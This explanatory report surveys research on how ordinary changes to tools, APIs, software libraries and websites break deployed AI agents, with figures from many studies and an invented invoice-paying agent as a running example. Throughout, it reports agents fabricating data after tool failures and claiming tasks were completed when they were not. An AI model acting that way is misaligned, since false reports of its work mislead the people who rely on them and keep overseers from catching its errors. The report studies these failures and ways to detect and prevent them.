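# How Ordinary Changes Break Deployed AI Agents: Benign Drift, Its Frequency and Its Measurement

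## What benign drift is and how it breaks an agent

Benign drift is a change in an AI agent's environment that happens after testing and is not intended to harm the agent. For example, a supplier might redesign its website, a bank might retire an old version of its payment service, or a government might raise a tax rate. These ordinary changes usually have a good reason, and the people who make them often do not know the agent exists. They can still break the agent because its developers built and tested it for the conditions before the change.

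### The parts of an agent

An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools, keep memory and act over many steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this software the harness and describes an agent as model plus harness. The model turns text into more text. The harness composes the input text (the prompt), runs the model's tool calls, feeds the results back and repeats the cycle until the task ends. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness also stores state, controls when checks run and recovers from failures. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's testing guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states explicitly.

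*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a high-level goal, splits it into sub-tasks, acts through tools, observes the results and revises its plan, while people oversee it far less often than it acts.

A dependency is anything outside the model that the agent relies on, such as websites, software libraries, the system clock, data feeds such as exchange rates, and APIs (application programming interfaces, the sets of calls through which one program uses another). For each tool, the harness gives the model a tool schema, a machine-readable description of the tool's name, parameters and types. Many agents also work from saved procedures, known as skills. *SoK*, a survey of skills by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy that picks the next action, a condition for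 stopping, and an interface through which the agent can call it. Unlike a plan, which serves one task, a skill persists from session to session, so it can remain in use after the facts its author relied on have changed.

### An agent that pays invoices

An invented case makes these terms concrete. A company in Ireland buys parts from a supplier in the United States, and its finance team uses an agent to pay the supplier each month. The agent follows a saved procedure:

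1. On the first working day of the month, log in to the supplier's website and open the list of invoices.
2. Read the number, date, due date and dollar amount of every unpaid invoice from the previous month.
3. Fetch the day's exchange rate from a data feed and convert each amount to euros.
4. Send each payment through the bank's API, with the invoice number as the reference.
5. Record the payments and email a summary to the finance team.

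The developers tested the agent in March, and it paid every invoice correctly. But the procedure depends on many more assumptions than it has steps. It works only if the invoice list fits on one page, the comma in "1,250.00" separates thousands, the feed quotes euros per dollar and not dollars per euro, the bank's API expects whole euros and not cents, and the clock used to work out "the previous month" is set to the right time zone. Nobody wrote down most of these assumptions, and changes by the supplier, the feed's operator, the bank or the maintainers of the software libraries in between could make them false.

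### What can change

*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts the changes that make saved procedures go stale into eight types: moved web addresses, version bumps, configuration changes, API migrations, deprecations (the phasing out of old features), schema changes, authentication changes and dependency updates. Some of these changes are interface drift, meaning they alter a tool's description or calling format but not its function. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) studies this kind of change. A breaking change makes a previously correct use of a dependency fail or give a wrong result. Renaming a parameter is interface drift, and it is also a breaking change if the service stops accepting the old name.

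Other changes leave every interface in place and alter the task. Let X be an input, such as an invoice, and Y the correct treatment of it. Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for the same input. In the notation of Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, it occurs between times t and u when

P_t(Y | X) ≠ P_u(Y | X).

Their example is tax law: after a reform, the same facts about a taxpayer may no longer add up to "compliant". (Webb and colleagues call this class drift and use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of X and Y. The narrower sense has the advantage of keeping a new rule apart from a new mix of cases.)

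Mix shift is a change in how often each kind of input occurs, P(X), while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Suppose the invoice agent handles 99% of ordinary invoices correctly but 80% of credit notes. If credit notes make up 2% of the documents, the overall error rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 1.4%. If their share rises to 20% after a wave of returns, the error rate rises to 4.8%, even though the agent treats each document as it did before.

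### Where drift ends and other causes begin

Benign drift differs from an attack because nobody intends harm. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the standard classification of computer failures, makes the same distinction between malicious and nonmalicious faults. Its nonmalicious class includes both mistakes and deliberate decisions that turn out badly, and so does benign drift. For example, an engineer might break an API by accident or remove a field on purpose to tidy it up.

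Random faults such as timeouts also involve no attacker, but they are temporary. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a testbed in which a call that hits a timeout, a network error or a locked database has an even chance of succeeding when retried, while six other types of fault persist however often the agent tries. Drift resembles the persistent faults because waiting does not restore the old state. A harness that responds to every failure by retrying can therefore cope with timeouts but not with drift.

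It is harder to rule out errors that the agent would have made anyway, because language models vary from run to run. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) had an agent collect breast-imaging reports from a laboratory's web portal, then repeated the job seven days later with the same patients. The portal's layout did not change, but the agent missed 5 of the 71 reports in the first round and none in the second. If the results had been reversed and the portal had gained a new logo between rounds, an observer might well have blamed the logo. Chattopadhyay and colleagues guard against this by isolating the cases that the model solved before the change. That removes consistent errors, but a case that the model solved once by luck can still fail on the next attempt without any drift, so repeated runs on the unchanged interface are also needed. More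 generally, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* that a drop in performance may reveal that something has changed, but identifying which component changed remains an open problem.

Some cases are borderline. If a bank switches off an old login method because criminals were abusing it, the bank is responding to an attack, but the attack was not aimed at the agent, so for the agent the change is benign drift. A website owner who adds a check to keep out automated visitors is harder to classify, because the owner intends to stop agents in general, though not to damage them.

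Drift can also make an attack possible. Jiang and colleagues observe that changes to APIs, tools and formats can invalidate a skill's assumptions without any edit to the skill, and that adversaries can exploit this. If the supplier gives up an old web address and a fraudster registers it, the invoice agent's procedure still directs it there. Avižienis and colleagues would call the stale address a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets an external one do harm. The theft that follows is an attack, even though drift created the vulnerability.

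*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) groups model updates and tool updates together as changes in the agent's own state. Here, a tool update counts as benign drift because the tool lies outside the model, but a new version of the model does not, even when it causes the agent to fail.

### From an assumption to a failure

A failure starts with something that the agent or its developers take for granted. Fan and colleagues use the term environment contract for a testable assumption about the outside world that must hold for a procedure to work. On their account, a value matters only because of how the procedure uses it. For example, a procedure depends on a version number in an installation command but not on the same number in a comment. A change in the world therefore causes a failure only if the procedure depends on what changed.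 Testers include harmless changes as negative controls to measure how often a drift detector raises a false alarm.

A change that violates a contract may have no visible effect at first. Avižienis and colleagues describe a fault as dormant until something activates it. An activated fault causes an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure occurs only when that error reaches the service that users receive. If the supplier alters its website on the 3rd of the month, the invoice procedure is stale but harmless for about four weeks.

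Suppose the supplier now shows ten invoices per page, and the agent runs in a month with fourteen. The agent may stop with an error, because its procedure calls for a total at the bottom of the list and the first page has none. It may adapt correctly, opening the second page and paying all fourteen. Or it may continue incorrectly, paying only the first ten, recording the month as complete and emailing the finance team that everything is settled.

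Kaynar and colleagues graded agents on nearly the same outcomes. They ran four agents on 30 multi-step tasks and injected faults into the tools. Of 2,100 runs, 45.6% ended correctly, 37.1% in an honest failure and 17.3% in a fabrication. A fabrication was a wrong or unsupported value that the agent presented as fact. The faults included timeouts, so these shares are not estimates for drift. The breakdown by fault is more relevant to drift. When the tool denied permission, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure and 15.3% in a fabrication. When the tool returned truncated but plausible data, 38.3% ended in a fabrication. In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported their sum, 32,000, as the total revenue "across all rows", when the true figure was $48,750.

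### Why carrying on wrongly is the worst outcome

If the agent stops, the company pays late and somebody loses an hour, but if it continues wrongly, the harm depends on what it does next. Syed and colleagues point out that a person can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement. An agent with access to a financial account, they note, may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone looks.

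The agent's own report makes discovery less likely. Anthropic's guide separates what an agent writes at the end of a task from the actual outcome: a flight-booking agent can announce a booking when the airline's database holds no reservation. A failure of this sort is a silent failure, one that raises no error or alarm that reaches a person in usable form. An agent that stops can fail silently as well, if its error message lands in a log that nobody opens. (Older engineering texts use the phrase differently. For Avižienis and colleagues a silent failure is one in which the system delivers nothing at all, and their term "unsignaled failure" comes closer to the present meaning.)

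### Why a language model carries on where a script stops

A fixed script follows exact instructions, such as clicking the button with a certain identifier or reading the field with a certain name. If the button or field is gone, the script typically raises an error. A language model generates a plausible next step from whatever text it receives, so it may continue even when a field is missing. This flexibility lets an agent open a second page that its procedure didn't include, but it also lets the agent replace missing data with a value that no tool returned.

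Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) isolated this behavior in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They forced Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool whose result was always unusable, so the only honest answer was to report the failure. Under a typical product prompt, 14.1% of the model's answers to 688 test questions were dishonest, nearly all because it presented a value that the result could not support. The rate depended on whether the tool signaled its failure. The model gave no dishonest answers when the tool returned an error, but 45.3% of its answers were dishonest when the tool reported success with the value blanked out. Two other conditions look much like drift. Outdated data led to 18.6% dishonest answers, and a response without the needed field, which would normally crash a script that looked up that field, led to 14.0%.

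Part of this tendency comes from the harness. Sethi and colleagues audited nine production agent frameworks and found none that specified what the model should do when a tool fails. Adding one sentence that required the model to declare the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%.

Better detection alone does not solve this problem. In many of the runs that Kaynar and colleagues studied, the agent accepted faulty data as valid when it first received it, which they call silent ingestion. But *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports that agents often pass on a bad value even after a warning. In its tests, an API ignored part of a request, such as a filter, and still returned a success code with a plausible count. Seven open-weight models gave wrong answers in 74.0%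 of these runs. A warning that the count had failed a consistency check lowered this only to 70.1%. Adding explicit permission to answer "cannot be determined" to the warning lowered it to 18.2%, and a harness that withheld the bad value lowered it to 1.7%. Newer models were no safer without protection, with three from the GPT-5.6 family giving wrong answers in 70.2% of runs on average.

The contrast with scripts holds mainly for changes that remove or rename something. A script would have passed on the wrong counts too, since the responses were well formed and no field was missing. Scripts with built-in fallbacks can also go wrong without reporting an error. Schulz and colleagues ran one alongside their agent on the laboratory portal. It selected the largest frame on the page, which was sometimes the wrong one and led to wrong downloads. Because the portal's layout did not change during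 the study, they could not test whether the agent would have handled a redesign better than the script.

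## Changes to APIs, tools and software libraries

An agent can encounter a change to one of its tools in three ways: the tool returns an error, the harness shows the model a new description, or only the results change. Errors are the easiest to notice. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials in which researchers injected faults into the tools of six models. The models recognized a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the correct format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a fault, so some of the 58.8% was probably luck. Asking the models to check the result of each call did not close the gap.

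A change is loud if the tool returns an error and quiet if it does not. A loud change can still end in a silent failure, because the agent may hide the error by inventing a result. A quiet change produces what *RITE* (2026), a test of e-commerce agents, calls a silent tool error, which is an output that fits the schema and raises no exception but is wrong.

### What the agent sees when a tool changes

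| Change | What reaches the agent | Loud or silent |
|---|---|---|
| Removed endpoint | An error, sometimes with the name of a replacement | Loud |
| Renamed or newly required parameter | An error, if the service checks its inputs | Loud, or silent if the service ignores what it does not recognize |
| Reworded description | New text in the prompt | Silent |
| Added tool | One more option to choose from | Silent if the agent makes a valid call to the wrong tool |
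| Merged tools | Errors for the old names | Loud |
| Changed meaning, same schema | Plausible values | Silent |

An endpoint is an address where an API accepts one kind of request. If the bank closes the endpoint the invoice agent uses for payments, every payment fails with an error.

A changed parameter causes an error only if the service checks the parameters it receives. For example, a bank API that does this rejects a payment that lacks a newly required purpose code. But suppose the supplier's API renames its `status` filter to `state` and ignores parameters it does not recognize. The agent still requests invoices with `status=unpaid`, receives every invoice, including those already paid, and may pay some of them twice.

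Rewording a tool's description or adding a new tool changes the text the model reads when it chooses which tools to call. The agent may then plan a different series of calls, all of which succeed, so the change produces no error. A change is even harder to notice when the meaning of a field or parameter changes but the schema stays the same. For example, if `status=unpaid` used to exclude disputed invoices and now includes them, the agent sends the same request, gets a response in the same format, and pays bills that the company is contesting.

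*AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents, also sorts faults by how visible they are to the agent. It groups schema drift with timeouts and refused permissions, and puts stale data and wrong answers in a separate group. The supplier's renamed filter doesn't fit this scheme well, because the schema has drifted but the agent sees only a wrong answer.

### Interface drift as edits to three parts

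Chattopadhyay and colleagues give interface drift a formal definition. They write a tool's interface as

I = (d, s, C),

where d is the description in plain language, s is the schema of its arguments, and C is the candidate set, meaning all the tools that the model can see and choose from. Drift is an operator Δ that turns I into a new interface Δ(I). It consists of three edits, applied from right to left:

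Δ = δ_c ∘ δ_s ∘ δ_d.

The edit δ_d changes only a tool's description, δ_s changes only its schema, and δ_c changes only the set of candidate tools. None of them changes what the tool does. For the invoice agent, δ_d might add an outdated example to the payment tool's description, δ_s might rename the tool's `reference` field to `remittance_text`, and δ_c might add a second tool for scheduling payments.

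Given a request x, the model M produces the call M(x, I) before the change and M(x, Δ(I)) after it. Drift is harmful when the first call is right and the second is wrong. The researchers translate the correct answer into the new field names before scoring, so a model that keeps using an old name gets no credit.

This definition leaves out removed endpoints and changed meanings, because Δ preserves what the tool does. It also assumes that the model receives Δ(I), which is true if the harness fetches the current tool list at the start of each session. If the harness keeps its own copy, the model receives I while the server enforces Δ(I). Experiments on the two situations give quite different results.

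### When the model sees the new interface

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the case in which the model is given the new interface. Their main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. They used 300 examples from DICE-BENCH (DICE-300), in which the model must work out a tool call from a conversation among several people, and 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL-200), which tests single calls across many APIs. DICE-300 had mild drift, with outdated examples and marketing language in the descriptions, renamed and reordered parameters, and one distractor (an added tool whose description overlaps with the correct tool's). BFCL-200 had stronger drift, with three distractors.

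On DICE-300 they also tested each edit separately:

| Edit | Original accuracy | Drifted accuracy | Repaired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.760 | 0.747 | 0.813 |
| Schema only | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.830 |
| Distractor tool only | 0.757 | 0.710 | 0.817 |
| All three | 0.763 | 0.713 | 0.813 |

The distractor tool caused nearly all the damage. Adding it led to 14 fewer correct answers out of 300, compared with four fewer for the new descriptions and two fewer for the new schemas. The original score varied by three answers from run to run, so the two smaller effects are hard to tell from noise. The size of the distractor effect may be specific to this test, because every DICE-300 task originally offered exactly one tool and the distractor introduced a choice. An agent that already chooses among forty tools might react differently to one more.

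Drift did more damage on BFCL-200. In the main run, accuracy after drift was 0.580, or 116 correct calls out of 200. Drift broke 45 calls that the model had previously got right, so the original accuracy was at most 0.805 (161 calls).

### Repairing a broken call

The same researchers built a repair layer, SchemaShield-Lite, that needs no retraining. It works as follows:

1. The model makes its call as usual.
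2. A validator, which is ordinary code, compares the call with the current schema. It checks the tool's name, the required fields and the structure of the arguments. A valid call goes ahead unchanged.
3. If the call names no tool, the harness asks the model to choose again from the visible tools.
4. Once the tool is settled, the harness sends the model a repair prompt with the conversation, the invalid call, the validator's list of errors, and a short card that lists the tool's current fields and types. The model gets one attempt, restricted to that tool.

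In the main runs, the repair raised accuracy from 0.717 to 0.813 on DICE-300 and from 0.580 to 0.805 on BFCL-200. It fixed 19 of the 22 calls that drift had broken on DICE-300 and 33 of the 45 on BFCL-200, and it broke none of the calls that still worked. Of the answers it improved, 10 of 29 on DICE-300 and 12 of 45 on BFCL-200 were already wrong before the change, so repaired accuracy can exceed original accuracy.

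A second attempt alone does not explain the improvement. In separate runs, repeating the same prompt reached only 0.727 and 0.610, and telling the model that its call was invalid and listing the tools reached 0.753 and 0.625. The third step also mattered, as an earlier version that skipped calls without a tool name reached 0.780 and 0.725.

The repair step ran on 16% of DICE-300 examples and 32% of BFCL-200 examples. It added 103,221 tokens to the 316,185 used for the drifted calls on DICE-300 (33% more), and 154,249 to the 327,289 used on BFCL-200 (47% more). In a timed rerun of BFCL-200, it added an average of about 3.5 seconds per example. Putting the short card in the model's first prompt may prevent much of the damage with less computation. With the card there and no repair step, accuracy under drift was 0.810 on BFCL-200, compared with 0.640 without the card.

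SchemaShield-Lite works well here because most of the broken calls were malformed. The validator could detect a fault in 20 of the 22 broken calls on DICE-300 and in all 45 on BFCL-200. It can't detect a complete, valid call to the wrong tool, and such calls would make up a larger share of the errors from a model that rarely leaves fields blank.

Results on other models were mixed. On BFCL-200, the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B improved from 0.635 to 0.845, but Llama-4-Scout improved only from 0.635 to 0.665. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the one closed model in the study, fell just from 0.865 to 0.840 under drift and recovered to 0.860. The study included no frontier model from 2026.

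### When the model works from an old description

The validator also depends on a current schema. If the harness holds an outdated copy, the validator approves outdated calls. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, studied this situation with the benchmark ToolQA-D, in which a model must call tools to answer questions about subjects such as flights or a personal calendar. GPT-4 rewrote the tools' names, parameters and response formats to produce two changed versions of the API. The prompt always described the original version, while the server ran either the original or a changed one, so the model could discover a change only from the server's responses. These included deprecation errors, which contain a notice that a tool is gone and a recommendation for a newer one.

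The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with the original API and with the second changed version, which no model was trained on.

| Model | Easy, original | Easy, changed | Hard, original | Hard, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 56.0 | 36.2 | 24.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2 | 60.2 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.5 | 10.7 | 14.9 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on the original API | 70.2 | 20.4 | 29.5 | 9.0 |
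| Llama 3 8B, trained with ToolEVO | 66.7 | 61.6 | 30.3 | 28.3 |

The two commercial models, both now old, lost 3 to 5 points on easy questions but 12 to 13 on hard ones. Fine-tuning on the original API made the small model better than either of them on easy questions, but the API change then removed most of that gain. The model had learned to rely on the usage in its prompt.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues propose a training method called ToolEVO as a remedy. The model practices on a changed API using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries several possible next calls at each step and spends more attempts on branches that look promising or that it has rarely tried. When a call fails, the model writes down what probably went wrong and tries again. When a new call works, the model adds the new usage to its prompt. The researchers collected about 30,000 trajectories this way and fine-tuned the model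 on successful ones.

Both habits contributed. Without the step that records new usage, accuracy on easy questions with the unseen API fell from 61.6% to 55.4%. Without reflection on failed calls, it fell to 41.7%. The result depends on informative error messages, because an API that returns only "not found" gives the model much less to learn from.

In further tests on Llama 3 models, changed parameters did more harm than changed tool names, and changed response formats did little. In the DICE-300 test, Qwen3.5-9B lost two answers out of 300 when parameters were renamed and reordered, but it could read the new parameter names in its prompt, while the Llama models had to infer them from errors. A harness that fetches the current schema may therefore matter more than the model's ability to adapt. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an API change also invalidates the usage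 patterns an agent has stored in memory.

### Renamed and redefined tools after fine-tuning

The weakness of the fine-tuned Llama model might come from fine-tuning in general or from the method used. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, with reinforcement learning, which lets the model attempt tasks and rewards it, in this case mostly for correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by each method to use 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing, their phone numbers, distances and ticket prices. They then changed the tools in ways that were absent from both models' training and tested both models on 880 questions.

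The table shows the percentage of correct answers. From the third row on, every change affects the tool that looks up adult ticket prices.

| Change | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Argument key `args` becomes `arguments` | 81.6 | 92.4 |
| Small addition to the tool's name | 66.9 | 90.9 |
| Synonyms in the tool's name | 78.5 | 87.7 |
| Random characters as the tool's name | 66.8 | 79.2 |
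| Same name, different function | 40.8 | 64.3 |
| Same name, new pricing rule | 68.9 | 92.3 |
| Tool returns an error | 45.7 | 54.3 |
| Tool returns an error that names a replacement | 48.9 | 88.5 |

The new argument key did not hurt either model's performance. The effect of renaming a tool varied from tool to tool. Changing `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` lowered the supervised model's score by 15 points, but similar additions to two other names lowered it by less than one point each.

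Changes of meaning did more damage, even though the new descriptions stated them. In one test, the ticket tool had returned half the original price during training and now returned a tenth. The model trained by reinforcement learning applied the new rule, but the supervised model often did not. In one example, it quoted the new factor correctly and then wrote that 18.8 divided by 0.1 is 94, which is the answer for a factor of 0.2, the old rule for children's tickets. If the provider had not updated the description, neither model could have known that the rule had changed.

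The last two rows of the table are directly relevant to removed endpoints. A working substitute was available in both tests. Naming it in the error message raised the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy from 54.3% to 88.5%, but the supervised model's only from 45.7% to 48.9%. An informative deprecation message is easy for an API provider to write, but it helps little unless the agent has learned to act on what its tools return.

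Reinforcement learning did not protect models against every change. When Lv and colleagues reversed the order in which tools depend on each other, so that a tool which used to supply an input now needed it, the two models trained this way scored 39.7% and 43.6%. Adding altered tool names, unexpected responses and unsolvable tasks to the supervised model's training examples cut its relative loss on the "same name, different function" test from 50.4% to 4.1%. The researchers repeated part of the comparison with a live driving-distance service in place of one simulated tool and saw the same patterns.

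### Merged and added tools

Merging tools does more harm than renaming them. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on household tasks in a text-based simulation. The models learned to use 13 tools, such as `Go` and `Take`, and were then tested with either the same tools under new names or a version that merged them into five. In the merged version, "go to drawer 1" changed from a call to `Go` to a call to `ReceptacleControl` with the action `navigate_to`.

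The 7-billion-parameter model still worked with the new names. With merged tools, its success rate fell by 47.8 points when its harness gave it only one-line tool descriptions, and 81.2% of its calls were invalid. It generated plausible names such as `GoTo` and `GoToLocation`, which existed in neither version. Each of these calls produced an error, so the change was easy to detect, but the error message indicated only that the format was invalid, and the model did not recover.

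The harness made a large difference. Another copy of the model was trained with fuller descriptions, a list of the tools usable at each step and a note of what it was carrying. Its success rate fell by only 17.3 points, from 86.9% to 69.6%, and 95.7% of its calls were valid. However, the simulator supplied the list of usable tools, and few real services provide one. The worst result came from training with a different algorithm and the sparse harness. That model succeeded 2.7% of the time with merged tools, compared with 13.5% before any training.

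An agent may also fail to use an added tool that would help it. Lv and colleagues offered their two models shortcut tools that each did the work of two calls. The supervised model still made about 2.9 calls per task, while the model trained by reinforcement learning went from 2.68 calls to 2.49 with one of the shortcuts. An agent can complete a task without using the shortcut, so a test of accuracy alone does not detect the missed improvement. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) addresses this by comparing successive versions of a set of tools. It identifies the tasks for which the best route has become more or less efficient, and separately scores how well an agent finds the improvements and adapts to the deteriorations.

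### Reworded descriptions and stronger models

The experiments on fine-tuning and merged tools tested changes only on small open models, and SchemaShield-Lite used one older closed model as a check. The best evidence on stronger models comes from *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which uses 123 real servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* first studied how such servers change over time, then defined 11 kinds of modification and had language models apply them to the servers repeatedly. Performance dropped significantly across tests of 12 models, even for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This shows that drift can affect stronger models as well as small ones, but both models have since been superseded, so the result doesn't establish how the newest ones behave.

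One of its cases concerns a tool that finds train tickets. An agent called the tool with two cities, got all the trains between them and earned a perfect score. Then a parameter's description was changed to include an instruction to look up station codes with another tool first. The agent followed the instruction, but it then searched for trains between just two stations and missed the other trains. Its score dropped to 5, although no call failed.

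This case also helps explain why new descriptions did so little harm on DICE-300. Those edits added marketing language and outdated examples, but no instructions to act differently. The effect of a rewording probably depends less on how many words change than on whether the new text changes the agent's plan.

### Library updates and repairs that are still wrong

A software library runs inside the agent's own tools and scripts, so a new version takes effect as soon as somebody installs it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, collected 60 documented changes in the programming language Python, the JavaScript system Node.js and the database program SQLite. Some cause an error, such as the removal of a function, while others change a result without causing one. For example, Python's `sum()` now returns a more accurate total for decimal numbers, which may no longer match the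 totals stored in a company's ledger.

After such an update, language models can repair the procedures that depended on the old behavior. The study used 73 small procedures to measure how often a wrong repair passes the check meant to stop it. The update broke 66 of them: 34 with visible errors, 25 silently, and seven in ways that no available repair could safely fix. The other seven were controls that the update did not affect.

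In the main part of the study, models built their repairs from a menu of documented code fragments. This made it possible to run every possible repair on the real software, with inputs the models never saw, to find which repairs were wrong. The researchers then applied different release checks to the wrong repairs.

A check with typical inputs let through 41.0% of incorrect repairs. Adding a single edge input, written from the release note to exercise the documented change, reduced this to 6.5%. The check blocked 1.0% of correct repairs with or without the edge input. For quiet changes, which raise no error, the share of incorrect repairs let through fell from 57.1% to 8.0%. For loud changes, which do raise an error, it fell from 29.7% to 5.3%. Even when a change raises an error, many possible repairs remove the error without restoring the right result.

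These percentages depend on the menu of repair options. With a larger menu, 27.8% of wrong repairs passed on typical inputs, because most of the added wrong options failed visibly. Testing with the edge input reduced this to 4.5%. When the researchers added wrong options that matched the old output on typical inputs, 16.8% of those also passed on the edge input.

In a second part, three models wrote complete programs. The table covers the incorrect programs that ran without an error on the typical input. The percentages are averages over the documented changes.

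| Model | Wrong programs | Passed with typical inputs | Passed with edge input added |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 65 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6-luna, the low-cost version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, made the fewest mistakes, but the edge input caught a smaller share of its mistakes than of the other models'. With the edge input in place, 5.8% of its attempts ended in the release of a wrong program, compared with 2.9% for gpt-oss-20b and 4.3% for Qwen3.6. Its 23 wrong programs involve only nine documented changes, so this result is a warning rather than a firm estimate. The study did not test flagship models on writing repairs.

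The models' own tests were a poor substitute for the edge input. The tests that gpt-oss-20b wrote rejected 61 of its 94 correct programs because the model had predicted the wrong outputs. Chen, Zhu and colleagues got better results by having GPT-5.6-luna write up to three test inputs from the release note, then running the old program on the old version of the software to get the expected outputs. In the first part of the study, this check let through 7.0% of wrong repairs, nearly matching the researchers' own edge input. It requires a working copy of the old version, which is easy to keep for a library but often impossible for a web service that its owner has already replaced.

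### Changes by the model provider

Many agents access their model through a company's API, and changes to that API can break the agent's harness as they would any other program that depends on it. For example, the company may rename a parameter or close an endpoint. When the company retires a model version, requests for that version typically return an error.

A new model version can arrive on the provider's schedule and break a harness much as benign drift does, though it does not count as benign drift. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) lists model versions as a source of interface drift, alongside tool schemas, protocols such as MCP, and packs of reusable skills. In its hypothetical example, a harness prompts the model to always respond in JSON, a text format that programs can read. An upgrade slightly changes the model's style, and the program that reads its output crashes repeatedly.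 The paper gives no failure rates for this example.

The SchemaShield-Lite experiments offer some indirect evidence that switching models could remove most of an agent's protection against drift, even if its tools and harness stay the same. On BFCL-200, the same repair code recovered 33 of the 38 calls that drift had broken for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but only one of 11 for Llama-4-Scout. Llama-4-Scout often left out the tool's name, even when the harness asked again, so in 43 cases the repair code had no tool to work on.

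## Website and app redesigns

Many agents work through web pages designed for people, often because the service has no API. An API's owner usually publishes its interface and may warn programmers before changing it, but a website redesign seldom comes with a notice or error code that an agent could use, because people can find a moved button without help. How much a redesign affects an agent depends on the form in which it receives the page and whether it rereads the page each time it uses it.

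### What an agent receives from a page

A harness can give a model the same page in several forms. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues), a set of replica websites for testing agents, offers the page's code, its accessibility tree and a screenshot. A fourth form, the marked screenshot, adds a numbered box around each element the agent can use.

| Input | What the model receives | Redesigns likely to disturb it |
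|---|---|---|
| HTML | The page's code, with tags, attributes and text | Rebuilt code, extra layers, hidden elements |
| Accessibility tree | A shorter outline of headings, links, buttons and their labels, which screen readers also use | Missing or renamed labels |
| Screenshot | An image of the page | New colors, sizes and positions, icons in place of words |
| Marked screenshot | The same image with numbered boxes | The same changes, plus clutter that crowds the numbers |

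Suppose the supplier in the invoice example replaces the word "Invoices" in its menu with a paper icon. An agent that reads the accessibility tree still finds a link called "Invoices" if the developers kept the label, but an agent that works from screenshots has to recognize the icon. If the supplier instead rebuilds the menu with new code that looks the same, the screenshot doesn't change, but the label in the tree may disappear.

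### Appearance, structure and workflow

Changes in appearance alone seem to do little damage. *Affora* (2026) tested five kinds of page control in sixteen visual themes and six layouts. Agents that read the page's code completed 99.5% of the tasks across the themes, the same share as with plain browser controls. Agents that worked from pixels completed 92%, compared with 94% for plain controls. The code library used to build the controls did make a systematic difference, even though the tasks were equivalent. However, these were short tasks on single controls, and a full workflow gives an agent many more chances to make a mistake.

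*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on longer tasks, using 149 tasks on ten websites built for the study. The models received both screenshots and HTML at every step. On the original sites, they passed about 54% of the checkpoints on average. Cluttered code, with decoy elements and broken-up text, lowered this to 49.8%, and resized, rotated and shifted elements lowered it to 45.8%. Making some buttons need a double click instead of a single one caused the largest drop, to 31.3% if the page explained the new rule and 26.2% if it did not. Computer science students passed all the checkpoints in every condition.

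Few websites would require a double click, so the size of that last drop is a poor guide to ordinary redesigns. The ranking still makes sense, because an agent can look for a button that has moved, whereas a changed rule makes the usual action fail on a page that looks familiar. The agents also kept reporting success. In the worst case, they claimed to have completed 5.3 times as many tasks as they had.

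*WebEvolve* (Ge, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a student project's progress report, found a similar ranking with one small model. In a suite of tests on an imitation of Amazon, all 11 failures involved a changed workflow, and none involved moved buttons or alternative page designs. At least one of the 11 was wrongly counted as a failure, because the agent reached the shopping cart but the checking program required the word "basket" in the web address.

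A changed workflow can mislead an agent whatever form of input it uses. For example, the supplier might split its invoice list into two tabs, "New" and "Viewed", and move each invoice to the second tab once someone in the finance team opens it. The first tab still shows a list of unpaid invoices, so the agent pays those and reports that it has finished, missing any unpaid invoices in the second tab.

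Redesigns can also help agents. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes four design rules, and applying any one of them raised success rates across models. For example, clearer visual states helped agents act on the right element. Averaging results over many redesigns can therefore hide failures, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others.

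### Reading the page afresh or replaying a stored step

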